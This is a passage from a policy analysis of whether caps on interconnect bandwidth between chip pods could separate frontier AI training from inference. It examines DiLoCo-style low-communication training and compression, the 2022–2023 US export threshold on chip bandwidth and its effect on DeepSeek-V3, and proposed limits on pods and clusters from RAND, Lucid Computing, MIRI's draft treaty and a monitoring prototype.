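The third premise is that the gap between training and permitted work will last. For text serving, the main use a cap is meant to spare, whether it does depends on how far training traffic can fall. Low-communication training has reduced that traffic a great deal since 2023.

### How DiLoCo works

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Instead of averaging gradients after every step, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure, which repeats in rounds:

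1. All pods start with the same weights.
2. Each pod trains on its own share of the data for *H* steps without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimizer, called the inner optimizer.
3. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The pods average these differences.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. Every pod receives the result and begins the next round.

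The saving comes from step 3. The difference contains one number per weight, so it is the same size whether it covers one training step or 500.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted the average difference, the new weights would be the mean of all the copies' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next one. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

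The rate formula for ordinary training needs only two more terms:

*T* = parameters × bytes per weight ÷ (step time × *H* × *C*)

*C* is the factor by which compression shrinks each update. The result is an average rate in each direction, assuming a pod sends one update and receives one combined update per round.

In the original method, the link is idle during the local steps and then carries the whole update while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments, synchronizes them at different times, and lets the chips continue training while a fragment is being sent. This lowers the link's peak data rate and hides most of the delay.

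An operator under a cap could also accept more idle chip time than a company normally would. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B across data centers with the original method, synchronizing every 300 steps. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 13.3 Gb/s (1.7 GB/s) between sites, compared with 324 Gb/s (40 GB/s) for ordinary training. Keeping them computing half the time required only 0.7 Gb/s (88 MB/s), compared with 126.5 Gb/s (16 GB/s). (They don't specify the direction.) Leaving chips idle half the time doubles the length of a run, which is expensive but far less than the hundredfold slowdown a cap is supposed to cause.

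### From 150 million to 72 billion parameters

The first DiLoCo models were very small. Scher and Thiergart cite the 2023 result that a 150-million-parameter model synchronized every 500 steps did about as well as one trained the ordinary way. A 2024 replication with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training when synchronizing every 125 steps, and worse still when synchronizing every 500.

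Later in 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers synchronized every 100 steps and sent updates as 8-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exchange took about 8.3 minutes and followed 38 minutes of training, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. It also reports that such infrequent synchronization hurt the model's performance.

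Charles and colleagues then made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with each method on the same amount of text, synchronizing the DiLoCo copies every 30 steps. With four copies, the 10-billion-parameter model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.29% higher than with ordinary training.

Google's researchers have since removed the need for copies to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever copies are ready. The system used eight copies and synchronized each fragment every 24 steps. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared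 with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. Two mixture-of-experts models also performed comparably, although each copy could balance the load on its experts only within its own data.

The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight copies spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the copies in one data center, while ordinary training between the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run across regions would reserve more bandwidth than the team did.

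Covenant-72B is much larger than any of these. Lidin and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and in March 2026 they described the run as the largest collaborative one of its kind. Participants could join or leave freely and earned rewards for useful updates. At most 20 contributed to any round, each with at least eight B200 chips. They synchronized every 30 steps by uploading heavily compressed updates to cloud storage.

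| Training run | Model size | Operations | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in data sent | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 | 100 | 200 times | Some loss of quality |
| Charles and colleagues (2025) | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 | 30 | 30 times | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² | 8 | 24 | 24 times | Nearly equal on benchmarks |
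| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 | 30 | 2,200 times | No matched run at this size |

*Operations are six per parameter per token. The reduction is relative to sending 16-bit gradients at every step.*

Covenant-72B's results are harder to interpret because nobody trained the same model in a conventional cluster for comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, ahead of two models that were trained in conventional clusters, LLM360's K2 (65.5%) and Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, behind K2's 82.9% and Llama 2's 84.3%. The three models used different training data, and Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B. The scores show that the method can produce a competent large model, but not how much computing power it wasted.

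### How far an update can shrink

Developers compress updates in two main ways: by storing each number in fewer bits and by leaving most of the numbers out.

Reducing the number of bits works well up to a point. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues cut it from 16 to four for a 2-billion-parameter model, the model's loss rose by only 0.09%. At two bits the loss rose by 32%, and at one bit by 83%, which they considered unacceptable.

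Covenant-72B went further by sending only the largest changes to the weights. Its method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, a 73-fold reduction from the 65,536 it would need at 16 bits per weight. Lidin and colleagues report the same saving as more than 146-fold, measured against 32-bit numbers.

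Each participant keeps a record of what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next update. Small changes in the same direction therefore add up until they are large enough to send. This method, called error feedback, probably explains why two bits per value worked here but failed in Google's test. Google's researchers suggest that more advanced compression might do better.

In principle, the positions could take as few as 7.36 bits each instead of 12, which would raise the saving from 73-fold to about 109-fold. But Lidin and colleagues found that encoding schemes close to that limit took too much extra work.

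### The adjusted ratio

Scher and Thiergart's baseline for Llama 3.1 405B is 131 GB/s in each direction for a pod of 128 H100s. Synchronizing every 30 steps would reduce it to

131 GB/s ÷ 30 = 4.4 GB/s (35 Gb/s)

Adding Covenant-72B's compression gives

131 GB/s ÷ (30 × 73) = 60 MB/s (480 Mb/s)

With Covenant-72B's reduction in communication, training on a pod would need about 700 times the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculate for inference on the same pod, down from 1.5 million times. That reduction is roughly a fifth of the 10,000-fold reduction they had assumed.

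The ratio is much smaller for the newer estimate based on DeepSeek-R1, which puts inference at about 1.4 MB/s per pod.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 405B, each direction | Ratio to inference | DeepSeek-R1, each direction | Ratio to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 131 GB/s | 1.5 million | 134 GB/s | about 100,000 |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 4.4 GB/s | 51,000 | 4.5 GB/s | 3,100 |
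| Every 30 steps, compressed 73-fold | 60 MB/s | 700 | 61 MB/s | 42 |
| Scher and Thiergart's assumed saving | 13.1 MB/s | 150 | 13.4 MB/s | 9 |

*Rates are averages at the pod boundary.*

With Covenant-72B's methods, the Llama estimate still leaves room for a cap that slows training a hundredfold, but the DeepSeek-R1 estimate does not. Both estimates are calculations, and nobody has published a run that combines this interval and this compression on a model of either size or on the largest models companies train today.

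Covenant-72B's traffic allows a check that relies less on extrapolation. Each participant sent about 2 GB after processing 11.8 million tokens, or 167 bytes per token. Text takes about two bytes per token, and the same chips could read prompts roughly three times as fast as they could train. Each participant therefore sent about 28 times as much data as its chips would have received if they had spent the same time reading prompts at full speed.

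Incoming traffic was much heavier because Covenant-72B had no central server to average the updates, so every participant downloaded everyone else's. With 20 participants, each one received 37 GB per round, 19 times what it sent, which raises the ratio to prompt text to about 530. Each participant's download grows with the number of participants. With Llama's 128 copies, each pod would have to receive 7.6 GB/s, more than the 4.4 GB/s it would need for uncompressed averages every 30 steps.

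The 60 MB/s figure therefore holds for incoming data only if a server outside the pods combines the updates and compresses the result again. Covenant-72B did not test that second compression. The combined update is harder to compress because each copy selects different weights, so the sum of 20 updates could contain changes to almost a third of the model. A cap on incoming data may be more effective against this method than the table suggests.

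The published link speeds also appear inconsistent with the published exchange time. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with each participant limited to 110 Mb/s (14 MB/s) for uploads and 500 Mb/s (63 MB/s) for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a 2 GB update would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 of them would take about ten minutes. The numbers would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case each participant's real capacity was eight times the published figures.

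It is also uncertain how well long intervals would combine with the large batches that developers already use. Covenant-72B's 11.8 million tokens between exchanges is not much more than the 8.4 million that each group of chips in Trinity Large processed in one ordinary step. Waiting 30 such steps would mean about 250 million tokens between exchanges, more than 20 times as many as in Covenant-72B. Charles and colleagues give some reason to think this could work, since they found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training. Their fitted curves imply that four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model train best with a total batch four to five times the usual size, though this is still far short of combining the full savings of both.

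### Limits of the method

Averaging works less well as the number of copies grows. Each copy learns from different text, so its parameters change in a different direction. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that these changes are almost perpendicular, so much of the movement cancels out when they are averaged. With 16 copies, the average is only a quarter as long as a typical change, and with 128 it would be about an eleventh as long. The team then averaged the lengths and directions separately, which helped considerably. Even so, going from eight copies to 16 lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on image benchmarks from 37.6% to 33.6%, although its text score held steady.

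No run described here used more than 20 copies of the model, whereas Llama 3.1 405B's training used 128. But a violator could accept a longer run instead of using more copies. Twenty pods of 128 H100s could perform all of Llama's training operations in about 14 months, which is 6.4 times as long as the 67 days for Meta's 128 pods, before counting any loss of quality.

Memory is a firmer constraint. Each pod must still hold a whole copy of the model with its optimizer data. SparseLoCo also stores an error for every weight, which Covenant-72B's participants moved out of chip memory during the local steps to save space. At about ten bytes per parameter, as in Kimi K3's checkpoint, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 4 TB and fit easily in 128 H100s. Kimi K3 itself would not fit, so each copy would have to span more than one pod. A cap would then also slow the traffic within each copy,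 which these methods don't reduce. A memory limit like Lucid Computing's would cause the same problem for smaller models.

Slow or broken machines (stragglers) hinder training less than they used to. In the original DiLoCo, every copy waits for the slowest one at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a mix of two chip generations in which the slowest copies ran 18% behind the fastest, then added further random delays. The system did useful work 84% of the time when it waited for all eight copies, and 100% when the central program proceeded without the late ones. But proceeding without them made the model worse, because most updates came from only one copy. Adding a short grace period for late copies restored the model's quality without making any copy wait.

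The largest gap in the evidence is scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as many in 2024. Low-communication training could still run into problems that appear only in very long runs or with very large models. Late in Covenant-72B's training, its loss stopped improving, and the team had to reduce the outer optimizer's step size.

### Why larger models may pay a smaller penalty

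The main reason to expect these methods to work at larger scale is that the loss penalty has mostly shrunk as models have grown. Charles and colleagues measured it across a range of sizes:

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
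| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

*Change in loss relative to ordinary training. For four copies at 4 billion parameters, the authors print +0.18%, but the losses they report give +0.27%.*

With two copies, DiLoCo overtook ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. With four, the penalty fell quickly at first as the models grew, then stayed at about 0.3%. This improvement was slower than predicted, since the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should have caught up with ordinary training by 10 billion parameters. The researchers may have put the two largest models at a disadvantage by predicting their settings from smaller models instead of tuning them.

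Part of DiLoCo's success also comes from its outer optimizer, which improves training even without reducing communication. A single copy of the model trained with it had lower loss than ordinary training at every size. Compared with that stricter baseline, using four copies raised loss by 2.1% at 35 million parameters, 0.65% at 2.4 billion and 0.48% at 10 billion, so the penalty was still falling at the largest size, though only slowly.

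More training data also seems to help. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight copies on 26 billion tokens, and it did slightly worse on both text and images than a model trained the ordinary way. With 1.3 trillion tokens, it did slightly better on both.

The penalties that remain are small compared with what a cap needs to achieve. Charles and colleagues' curve for ordinary training shows how much extra computing power would make up for a given increase in loss. Making up for a 0.3% penalty takes about 6% more computing power, and making up for the 1.1% penalty for eight copies takes about 25% more. Loss would have to rise by roughly a quarter to do as much damage as a hundredfold slowdown. Because the inefficiency of low-communication training is too small to rely on, a cap has to make the exchanges too slow or force the operator to use so many copies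 that averaging stops working.

Companies also have reasons to improve these methods that are unrelated to evading a cap. Google's team developed its version mainly to handle hardware failures, which become routine in very large clusters. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could drop broken machines and continue. Training with eight independent copies did useful work 88% of the time. The team also wants to use spare chips in distant data centers, where nobody has reserved much bandwidth. Progress on low-communication training is therefore likely to continue whether or not governments limit interconnect.

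So far, the cost that slow links would add to a much larger run has only been simulated. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over connections at home-internet speeds would roughly triple the hardware cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations but would not rule it out. Such a run would use about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond anything developers have publicly tested.

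## The US limit on chip bandwidth, 2022 to 2023

The caps discussed so far are only proposals, but the United States enforced a link-speed threshold for about a year. From October 2022 to November 2023, its export controls restricted the sale of an AI chip to China only if the chip was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The threshold applied to each chip rather than to a pod, and it governed what companies could sell, not how buyers used it. Even so, it provides rare real-world evidence of how slower links affect training.

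### The two conditions

The threshold comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the agency that runs US export controls. From October 21, 2022, exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This figure is the number of operations the chip performs, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.
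- Its total transfer rate was 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, both directions combined. With traffic split evenly, that is 300 GB/s (2.4 Tb/s) per chip in each direction.

The agency would normally refuse the license. The transfer rate counted all of the chip's connections except those to its working memory. Exporters had to use the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so anyone could check a chip from those documents, without measuring traffic or choosing an averaging period. The rule also covered chips that a buyer could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer couldn't comply by slowing the links with a reversible setting.

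*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) gives the clearest official explanation of the second condition. Kendler, who led export administration at the agency, said the restrictions applied only to chips that were very powerful and could also send information to other chips very rapidly, and that the agency had drawn its measures narrowly to limit the effect on commerce. The bandwidth condition made the rule more lenient by exempting powerful chips with slower links. The agency presumably considered such chips less useful for work that needs thousands of chips at once.

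A lower tier of the rule covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s, again with both directions combined. It required licenses for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not to China. An older entry on the same control list shows how outdated a fixed speed threshold can become. It covers microprocessors with more than one port for connecting directly to other processors at 2.5 MB/s, which is 240,000 times slower than the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s.

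### Chips designed to fit the rule

Both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of the A100, which NVIDIA had introduced in 2020. NVIDIA responded with two chips for the Chinese market whose bandwidth was below the threshold. The A800 was an A100 with its chip links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. For the H800, NVIDIA cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. NVIDIA also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic speed, which slowed traditional scientific simulations but not AI training.

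| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Processing performance | Chip links, both directions combined | Chip links, each direction | Restricted for China, 2022 rule | Restricted for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | about 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | about 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
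| H800 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 trillion | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | No | No |

*Speeds are rated maximums per chip. The links are NVIDIA's own chip links and don't include the connection to the network.*

Even in theory, these cuts could not slow training much. A run that spent all its time waiting for the chip links would take 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s, and 1.5 times as long on A800s as on A100s. Cleanly separating frontier training from legitimate workloads requires a slowdown of about a hundredfold.

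### Why the agency dropped the condition

The agency announced a new rule on October 17, 2023, that removed the limit on interconnect bandwidth. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and a review of the first rule's effect on national security. The rule itself, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), states more specifically that the agency had learned that some chips outside the old limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already restricted.

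The new rule restricted any data-center chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. It also restricted chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with three smaller ones. At a density of 5.92, a chip needs an area of about 270 square millimeters to reach 1,600 and about 811 to reach 4,800, which is close to the largest size that factories can print in one piece.

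Removing the bandwidth condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips already exceeded the performance threshold of 4,800. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported, however, that officials expected the density threshold to capture them.

One passage in the new rule contradicts the press release. A company had asked how to calculate the transfer rate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was keeping that measure in the revised entry for restricted chips. This looks like a drafting error, because the limits later in the rule don't include a transfer rate.

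### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days for the cluster. It compares this with 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and concludes that the Llama model performed no better.

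DeepSeek's engineers describe two choices as direct responses to the H800's slower links. First, they avoided tensor parallelism during training because it relies on fast links between chips. Instead, they divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Second, they moved much of the traffic to the cluster network. Each server had eight network cards, one per chip, and each card could carry 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) each way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that all-to-all exchanges ran at more than 40 GB/s, so the exchanges used most of each card's capacity.

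The engineers also reduced the time chips spent waiting for data. They sent each token to experts on no more than four servers, which limited network traffic. They scheduled the work so that chips could compute on one part of a batch while exchanging data for another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this could completely hide the delay from expert and pipeline traffic. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

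A rough calculation suggests that the slower links did little harm. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 330 trillion per second for each H800. The same calculation for Llama gives about 340 trillion per second for each H100. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours mainly by training a model that needed far fewer operations.

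This comparison may hide some of the cost of the slower links. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which both chips process at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so the same software might have run faster on H100s. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions doubts about whether DeepSeek's training figures are reliable. It quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the real problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, which suggests that the number of chips mattered more to DeepSeek than link speed.

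The run shows that a modest cut in link speed did not prevent near-frontier training. It is much weaker evidence about a cap on pods, because the 2022 limit was far looser. That limit allowed a chip 300 GB/s in each direction, about 300 times what its share of Llama's gradient exchange required. A single chip could send data 2,400 times as fast as Lucid Computing's proposal would allow for an entire pod of 72 chips.

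The rule also did not restrict cluster networks, which DeepSeek depended on. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 groups and spread each layer's experts across 64 chips, so one complete set of experts occupied 1,024 chips. A cap that divided the cluster into pods of 72 or 128 chips would have split that set, and DeepSeek would have had to rearrange the training or wait for traffic much heavier than gradients to pass between pods. A pod cap would therefore be a much harder obstacle than the limit on chip bandwidth that DeepSeek overcame, although the run shows how far engineers will redesign a system to suit the hardware they can get.

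### The H20 and the needs of inference

After the 2023 rule, NVIDIA designed another chip for China, the H20. Link speed no longer counted, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100, but the chip had much less computing power. Its processing performance of 2,368 was just under 2,400, where the new rule's second tier began for chips of moderate density.

The H20 was much less suited to training. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum essay, describes the later H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. By the ratings in the table, the H800 was 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. If training time depends only on arithmetic speed, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 19 million chip-hours on H20s, or just over a year on a cluster of 2,048. The actual time might be shorter, since a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data.

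The H20 was more competitive for inference, because it had the fast memory and links that decode needs. Moonshot AI's researchers, for example, assigned decode to H20s.

A limit of 600 GB/s on chip links alone would therefore have restricted the H20 and allowed the H800, even though the H800 was much better for training. A lower limit would not have fixed this, because expert traffic during decode can be about 28 times a chip's share of Llama's gradient exchange. A chip-level limit low enough to slow gradient synchronization would slow mixture-of-experts serving first. DeepSeek serves its models on H800s, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes, so the slower links affected its inference as well as its training.

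### The rules in late 2026

Interconnect bandwidth reappeared in an order to one company, though it has not returned to the published thresholds for restricting AI chips sold to China. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a license to send China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The order targeted the H20, whose main strength was inference. That July, NVIDIA said the government had promised to grant licenses for the chip.

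The 150 GB/s figure in the lower tier also appears to have remained in place, because the 2023 rule's summary mentions only a change to that entry's technical notes. The entry still doesn't require a license for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted a different bandwidth condition in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales to China. It agreed to review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies. JD Supra, a legal news service, explains that DRAM bandwidth is the speed between a chip and its memory, traffic that the 2022 rule had excluded; a chip can therefore meet the new condition regardless of how fast its links are.

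A rule the agency released on November 16, 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a license to supply a data center that will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s. The limit applies to one data center or to several that are "linked".

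The definition of "linked" could bring interconnect back into the rules, because low-communication training can combine distant data centers over slow connections. Neither the Vanguard article nor CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* mentions a minimum network speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has avoided setting such a number before. Its 2022 rule defined a supercomputer by the computing power it had within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). When a company asked in 2023 whether the type of interconnect mattered, the bureau replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in one location, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. It added that computers connected over the internet across long distances would not count, but it did not say how fast a network must be.

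## Proposed limits on pods and clusters, tested against the workloads

The US rule limited single chips. Researchers who design AI agreements mostly want to limit groups of chips instead, because the traffic between groups distinguishes training from other workloads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which limit bandwidth or latency. All five combine these limits with other checks. Four include on-site inspections, three include measurements taken outside the chips, such as power draw, and two include rerunning declared work to check the operator's account of it.

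The published limits range from 1 Mb/s to 25 Gb/s. Much of that 25,000-fold difference exists because the limits serve different purposes and apply in different places.

### Fixed sets and capped pods

The earliest of these ideas is the fixed set, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND introduced in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a small number of chips that have fast links to each other but can't easily be connected to other chips. The manufacturer builds in this limit, so a buyer can use each set but can't join many of them into a training cluster.

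The fixed set is more a hardware design than a threshold. Its effect depends on how many chips a set contains and how much bandwidth remains between sets, and the manufacturer must choose both before anyone knows which models the chips will serve. A set of eight H100s would have been too small even for Llama 3.1 405B, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A later paper by O'Gara and colleagues, on which Kulp was also a lead author, describes an adjustable cap, which avoids this guesswork but needs a regulator to manage it.

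Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips already in data centers. The operator would divide them into pods of 128 and install network equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to either normal or 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction. Inspectors would check the switch during visits and by camera. Because the limit is outside the chips, the parties could raise it if large training runs became safe, but a country that left the agreement could remove it just as easily.

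Lucid Computing proposes a limit a thousand times looser, 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction for a pod of 72 chips. The company sized its pod for a model of about six trillion parameters and allowed for prompts with images. An appendix, which the company says it generated with an AI research tool, estimates that a busy pod would take in 5 to 6 MB/s of text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if many prompts included images. Nobody has tested these estimates, though the text figure is not far from the 3.2 MB/s implied by vLLM's measurements on newer chips.

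The looser limit also has a narrower purpose, since Lucid Computing wants to deter only the pre-training of models larger than those the pods may serve. Three other rules supplement the cap. The first limits each pod's memory and storage. The second requires a router to assign every request to a pod at random, which makes it hard for pods to exchange data with particular partners. The third restricts pods to inference, so web searches and any programs a model calls have to run elsewhere.

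Permitted users would notice the random routing. A follow-up question would usually reach a pod without the conversation's KV cache, so the pod would have to process the whole conversation again. Without any cache reuse, a service like DeepSeek's would have to do more than twice as much prefill work. Lucid Computing expects some loss of performance and suggests letting an overloaded pod briefly refuse new requests. The inference-only rule would cause more trouble for researchers, who often install software, inspect a running model or read data directly from storage.

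### The draft treaty's 25 Gb/s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s) as part of its definition of a "covered chip cluster", not as a cap. Operators would have to keep covered clusters in declared facilities and open to monitoring. Each country would also have to update a register of its clusters, including their interconnects, at least every 90 days.

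The rules cover clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Bandwidth is only one of three tests for whether chips form a cluster. Chips also count as one cluster if they are in the same place or if their owner has networked them to work together. Chips in the same data center therefore form a cluster regardless of how fast their links are. The draft treaty gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and "every supercomputer" as examples.

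The bandwidth test therefore matters only for chips in different places. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of speed. MIRI wanted a speed below that of AI hardware but above almost any internet connection outside a data center, so that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. The rule could still catch some harmless arrangements: two university groups with twelve H100s each would become a single covered cluster if a 100 Gb/s research network joined their servers.

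The size limit follows from the treaty's limits on training. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². By its estimate, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. A group of chips small enough to go unregistered would therefore be too slow to complete a prohibited run on its own.

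Low-communication training weakens that reasoning, because small groups no longer need fast links to work together. INTELLECT-1's servers, for example, had eight H100s each, half the size limit, and sent updates of about 10 GB in roughly 8.3 minutes. If each server sent its update once, that is about 160 Mb/s (20 MB/s), far below 25 Gb/s even when summed over all 14 servers. Only the test of whether servers work together would have covered them. At 6 × 10²² operations, the run would have needed approval but would not have been illegal.

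MIRI acknowledged this problem in April 2026. It wrote that joint work across small sites was already covered, but that inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove it was part of a larger network. MIRI simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments, then expanded the definition to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

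The amendment cuts the number of A100s allowed in an unregistered group from 50 to 16, because an A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power but can have the same 80 GB of memory. In MIRI's simulation, this change nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier run and required five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a run to need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it, so MIRI relies at least as much on informants and inspections as on the definition. The drawback is that a laboratory with 20 old A100s would now have to register, although they have only the computing power of six H100s.

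For clusters in declared facilities, a different provision lets the technical body that administers the treaty restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The draft treaty gives no figures, so someone would still have to set the limits.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to find such a threshold by experiment. Aaron Scher, a co-author of both the 1 Mb/s proposal and the draft treaty, supervised their project, so it is not an independent check on either. They rented two servers, or nodes, from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Each node had two 80 GB A100s, and a single 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link joined the nodes. The chips inside a node communicated at about 32 GB/s in each direction, roughly a twentieth of the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin give for well-equipped A100 servers.

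For prohibited work, they trained two small language models across both nodes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for 400 steps and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture of experts. For permitted work, they generated text with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2. They then trained Llama 3.1 again with DiLoCo, synchronizing the nodes every 500 steps.

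| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | lower, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text generation | about 10 KB/s |

*The published figures don't separate the two directions. A summary chart in the same report puts ordinary training at about 1 GB/s.*

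DiLoCo cut the total data sent between the nodes from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The report doesn't explain why the drop was only a hundredfold when the nodes synchronized 500 times less often. The remaining spikes were still thousands of times higher than text traffic, so the monitoring system easily detected them.

Based on these results, the two researchers proposed one alert for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly alert is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB an hour averages 0.56 MB/s. They estimate that engineers could install such monitors in a couple of person-weeks. Their version runs on the operator's own machines and relies on the operator to report honestly. They describe it as trivial to falsify. At about the same time, a group called Amodo built a hardware version, in which a separate network processor applies the limit to each tray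 of chips.

### What the prototype leaves open

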